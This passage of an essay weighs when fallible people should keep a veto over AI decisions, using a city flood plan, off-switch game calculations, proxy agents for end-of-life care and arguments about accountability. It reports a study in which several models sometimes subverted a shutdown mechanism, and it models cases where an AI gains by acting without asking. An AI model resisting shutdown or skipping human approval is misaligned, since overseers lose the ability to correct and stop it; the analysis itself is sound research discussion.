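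| | Action is good with probability 0.9 | Action is good with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ask someone who never errs | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Ask someone who errs 10% of the time | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Ask someone who errs 25% of the time | 2.55 | 1.2 |
| Ask someone who errs 50% of the time | 1.5 | 0 |

An official who is wrong a quarter of the time should be able to veto an AI's decision when the AI's confidence is low, but not when it is high and justified.

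The official may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If the official rejects a share *c* of bad actions and a share *f* of good ones, a veto over the confident AI changes the result by 0.6*c* − 3.6*f*. The veto helps only if the official is more than six times as likely to reject a bad action as a good one. An official who objects only to definite faults might achieve this. If they reject half the bad actions and 5% of the good ones, the veto improves the result by 0.12. In the advice experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw plain advice that conflicted with their first answer rejected 44% of the bad advice and 34% of the good. At those rates, the veto would lower the result by 0.96 with the confident AI but raise it by 0.24 with the unsure one.

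Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs less often when more is at stake. Such a person rarely lets a disaster through, which makes the veto more attractive. The assumption is reasonable when large losses are easy to see. It fits deep uncertainty poorly, because the plan that would ruin the city in 2100 may look no worse than the others.

So far the official and the AI have had the same facts. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each party know something the other doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which of two operating system versions is running, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

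| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks whether to run the code, the user does best by agreeing only on the new version, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It is better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI then acts alone where a mistake does little harm and asks where one would crash the computer. If the two could tell each other what they know, they would run the code only when it matched the version, for an average of 2.

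Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely decide alone. The city is rarely in that position. The AI may know more about tides and the residents more about the river, so a conversation where each learns what the other knows should be more useful than a yes or no at the end. But Garber and colleagues also find that making the person better informed can make it optimal for the AI to ask less often.

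### When the AI's own confidence is misplaced

The calculation above assumed the AI's probabilities were correct. Suppose the AI gives the action a 0.9 chance of being good when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the official is wrong a quarter of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 3.0 and asking the official is worth 2.55, so it acts, even though at a probability of 0.6 acting is worth 0 and asking is worth 1.2.

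Requiring the AI to ask loses 0.45 if its confidence is justified and gains 1.2 if it is overconfident in this way. If *m* is the chance that the AI is overconfident, always requiring it to ask is better when 1.2*m* > 0.45(1 − *m*), or when *m* is above about 27%. A council that thinks there is a one in three chance the AI has misjudged the coast this badly should therefore keep its veto, even though its official is often wrong.

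A well-designed AI would allow for this possibility and lower its own probability, but it can't allow for a factor that its model leaves out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using a robot that receives orders from a fallible person. A robot that obeys every order can never do better than the person giving the orders. A robot that estimates what the person wants from a series of orders, and acts on that estimate, can do better than the obedient one. In simulations, however, a robot whose model omitted some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. Including irrelevant factors did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient and the robot still learned what mattered.

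Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect the omission. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each order on its own. A complete model nearly always can, so if the robot's model often can't, it probably lacks something and the robot should keep obeying. Suppose the city's AI has a model that leaves out the river, and residents keep rejecting walls that would trap the river. The AI could treat these rejections as mistakes and learn to discount the residents, but the proposed check would lead it to treat them as a sign that its model is incomplete.

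This is the strongest argument for letting fallible people keep a veto under deep uncertainty, where models are most likely to leave something out. But the veto helps only if people notice what the AI has missed. The check also needs a series of orders, so the city would have to run it on smaller decisions before the flood plan.

Even an AI that shares the council's aims may have reason not to ask. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The hotel's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would say "yes" 90% of the time, and the hotel is worth 45 on average when she does. But if the assistant mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, with probability *g*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*g*, so booking at once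 is better when *g* exceeds about 1.2%.

Neth adds that agents without precise probabilities may prefer to avoid information even when it is free. Suppose an AI thinks a plan is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 2, for an expected value of 0.5, and has no idea how reliable the council is. If the council approves, the probability that the plan is good equals the council's reliability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the council objects, the range is the same. An AI that judges plans by the least favourable probability would do nothing after either answer, which is worth 0. By its own standard, it therefore does better to act without asking. Designers who want cautious machines for deeply uncertain problems can't assume that caution will make the machines defer.

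People may also look less reliable to a machine than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually train language models on human choices between two answers without letting people say that the two are incomparable. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other next month. A council torn between dry homes and a working harbour might do the same. To a machine that assumes one option must be better, the council seems to err half the time, and at that error rate asking is no longer worthwhile, even for an AI that is unsure what people want. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that machines need to allow for incomplete preferences and, to defer to people who err, must represent their uncertainty about what people want.

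### Values that no forecast settles

That council isn't making a factual mistake. The AI may forecast exactly how many boats would lose their moorings, but the forecast doesn't show whether the fishing families' loss matters more than dry streets. If no fact settles the question, the AI's greater accuracy doesn't justify giving it the last word.

Defenders of automated decisions often make the legal argument that people have no right to a human decision, only to a better one. Cox replies that this assumes someone knows what "better" means. Defenders may answer that when people are unsure which standard is right, they should pick one and build it into the machine. Cox objects that this ignores how much is at stake under the rejected standards and can lead people to accept a plainly worse option.

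Both problems can arise in the city. Suppose the council is 60% inclined to count only money and 40% inclined to also give the fishing community heavy weight. These figures are invented. Suppose too that points under the two standards are comparable.

| Plan | Money only | Fishing community counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Wall across the harbour | 10 | −100 |
| Wall with a gate | 9 | 50 |

A machine that uses only the likelier standard picks the wall across the harbour because it scores one point higher. If the gate cost no more than the wall, so that both plans scored 10 on money, the machine would rank them equally, even though the gate would be better under the other standard.

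The strongest objection is that people can keep control of values without approving the plan. The council could make the decision about values by setting the weights for both standards, then let the AI pick the gate. Cox notes that engineers are already working on machines that are uncertain about their objectives. This works if people can state what they value before they see the options, but they often find out what they care about only when a particular plan threatens it.

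End-of-life care is a hard case for both sides, because the decision depends heavily on one person's values and that person may be unable to speak. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an AI agent to represent them. Participants told the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life when relatives disagree. In each one, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed. Their latest answers went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

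Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had just chosen the opposite of what it recommended and then changed their minds. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases (about 75%). A rule picked with hindsight, to resuscitate only in the two of five situations with the best prognosis, would have matched 53. The study therefore gives little evidence that the agent had learned what made each participant different.

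The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped people see what they wanted, or may simply have persuaded them. Nobody can settle this by checking the answer, because the only standard is the person's own view, which the agent may have altered. Participants suggested several roles for such an agent, including a tool for working out their wishes, a legal proxy, and a proxy whose decisions a person must approve.

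The study weakens the assumption that giving a human the last word protects a patient's values. Once a patient can't decide, someone else has the last word. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies misstated patients' wishes in about a third of cases, and six of their own 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust as a proxy. The proxies' accuracy isn't directly comparable with the agent's, because the agent's users could still speak for themselves and had just told it their preferences. But if a patient's only other option is a stranger, an AI that has recorded the patient's wishes may represent their values better.

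### Someone who has to answer for it

Residents who lose their homes to a flood plan may want, besides a good plan, a decision-maker who had to face them, hear their objections and risk losing office. On this view, a council owes residents someone who answers to them, and software can't fill that role because it has no office to lose.

Cox gives reason to doubt the part of this argument that depends on explanations. The losing party in a court case wants to know how the judge reached the decision and what justifies it, and wants the two accounts to match. A judge who is unsure which of two legal standards is right might sensibly choose the ruling that is tolerable under both, then write an opinion defending it under one. The opinion may be sound, but it doesn't describe how the judge decided.

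The argument about sanctions still holds, since residents can vote councillors out whether or not their explanations are candid. The main objection to it is that residents could equally punish a council for choosing a bad AI. People already hold ministers responsible for agency decisions they never see. Answerability therefore requires someone to choose the system, set its limits and take the blame, but not to approve each decision.

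This objection is strong for routine decisions. It is weaker for a one-time plan to reshape the city, because the council can say that it chose a reputable system in good faith, leaving residents with nobody to hold responsible for moving their district. But a councillor who merely signs what the AI proposes gives residents little more accountability, so accountability is a reason to have a person decide only if that person actually makes the decision.

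### Judgement that people stop using

People learn to judge by judging. In *AI and Phronesis*, the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman apply this to AI using Aristotle's idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Judges who follow sentencing software and managers who let software screen applicants get less practice at making these decisions themselves. If that happens in enough areas of life, people may lose some of the ability. For an Aristotelian this is a loss even if every decision improves, because exercising good judgement is part of living well. It is also a practical risk, since people who have stopped judging can't take over when a system fails. The fall in detection rates among Polish doctors after they began using AI fits this worry, though it may have other causes.

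If people who judge badly keep the last word so that they can develop their characters through practice, their mistakes can harm others. It would be wrong, for example, to let a district flood for the sake of its councillors' development. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if a future AI's beliefs were more likely to be true than ours on most topics, we should defer to it whenever feasible. People already defer to doctors and engineers without obviously becoming less wise.

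As a compromise, people could reason through a decision as fully as they can and also heed the AI's conclusion. They would still exercise their own judgement, much as councillors do when they write down their view before opening the AI's list. But this doesn't settle who prevails if the people and the AI still disagree. The council can reason carefully about a plan, learn from the comparison, and still let the AI's choice stand.

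The council can also practise on decisions where mistakes do little harm. Suppose the AI makes the right choice in 90% of the city's small drainage decisions and the council in 70%. If the council keeps one decision in ten for itself, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. It is doubtful that skill at drainage carries over to a plan for 2100, but the same doubt applies to practice on any decision with quick feedback. The need to preserve skill is therefore a reason to keep some decisions, but seldom a reason to keep a particular high-stakes one.

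### Someone able to undo it

The sluice that the AI wants to open can be closed again, so having the last word might mean being able to reverse a decision rather than approve it in advance. People may be much better at seeing that a marsh is flooding the road than at predicting it. Suppose the AI acts at once with a 0.9 chance of success, and stopping a bad action early limits the loss to 2 instead of 6. If the council catches a share *d* of bad actions in time and never stops a good one, this arrangement is worth 3.0 + 0.4*d*. That is better than asking an official who errs 10% of the time if *d* is above 0.45, and better than asking one who errs 25% of the time whatever *d* is.

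People who judge badly can also reverse good decisions. A council that judges by results may close the sluice after one bad winter, even if the plan was sound. And many decisions under deep uncertainty go wrong slowly or can't be undone, so by the time anyone notices that a wall is in the wrong place, thousands of people may live behind it. The power to reverse a decision is most useful when its faults appear early, which isn't the case for the decisions people find hardest to judge.

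The system must also accept being stopped. Benavoli and colleagues cite a study in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, meaning that no gain on the task could outweigh it. This would protect the council's power to intervene, but it would also let the toddler in the car shut the system down, so someone has to decide in advance whose instructions count.

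### Equal judges, and a better machine

How strong these reasons need to be depends on how much accuracy people give up by acting on them. Suppose the council and an AI each pick the better of two plans 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 58% of cases, and are then right about 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so following the council loses no accuracy, and even a weak reason is enough to favor it. The council should have the last word because it can answer to residents for its choice and gets practice in making it. Disagreement is also a sign that the plan needs another look before anyone builds it.

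Now suppose the AI is clearly better than the duty officer at deciding, within minutes, whether to close the storm gates in the city's harbour. Over ten years and 200 such decisions, the AI gets 2% wrong and the officer 10%, so giving the officer the last word means about 20 mistakes instead of 4. None of the four reasons seems to justify the 16 extra mistakes. People can control the values and the system without a veto over each closure. The council can decide in advance how to weigh stranded boats against flooded homes, answer publicly for the system it bought, run drills to keep its officers in practice, and let them reopen the gates after a false alarm.

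Cox's question about the scope of choice helps distinguish the storm gates from the flood plan. People can resolve their uncertainty about standards once, with a rule for many cases, or case by case, and the two approaches can give conflicting results. Cox thinks a general rule is probably right for self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate in an emergency. In a court, working through the hard case may be the point. The storm gates are like the car, but the flood plan is more like the court case because the city makes the choice once, has months to argue about it, and may learn what it values by arguing.

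That is a reason for people to deliberate about the plan, though it wouldn't be decisive if someone could show that the AI chose much better. The city can count mistakes in operating storm gates and measure how much accuracy it loses when people can veto the AI. It can't do this for a plan that runs to 2100, so it can't tell whether keeping the last word would make its decisions less accurate, or by how much.
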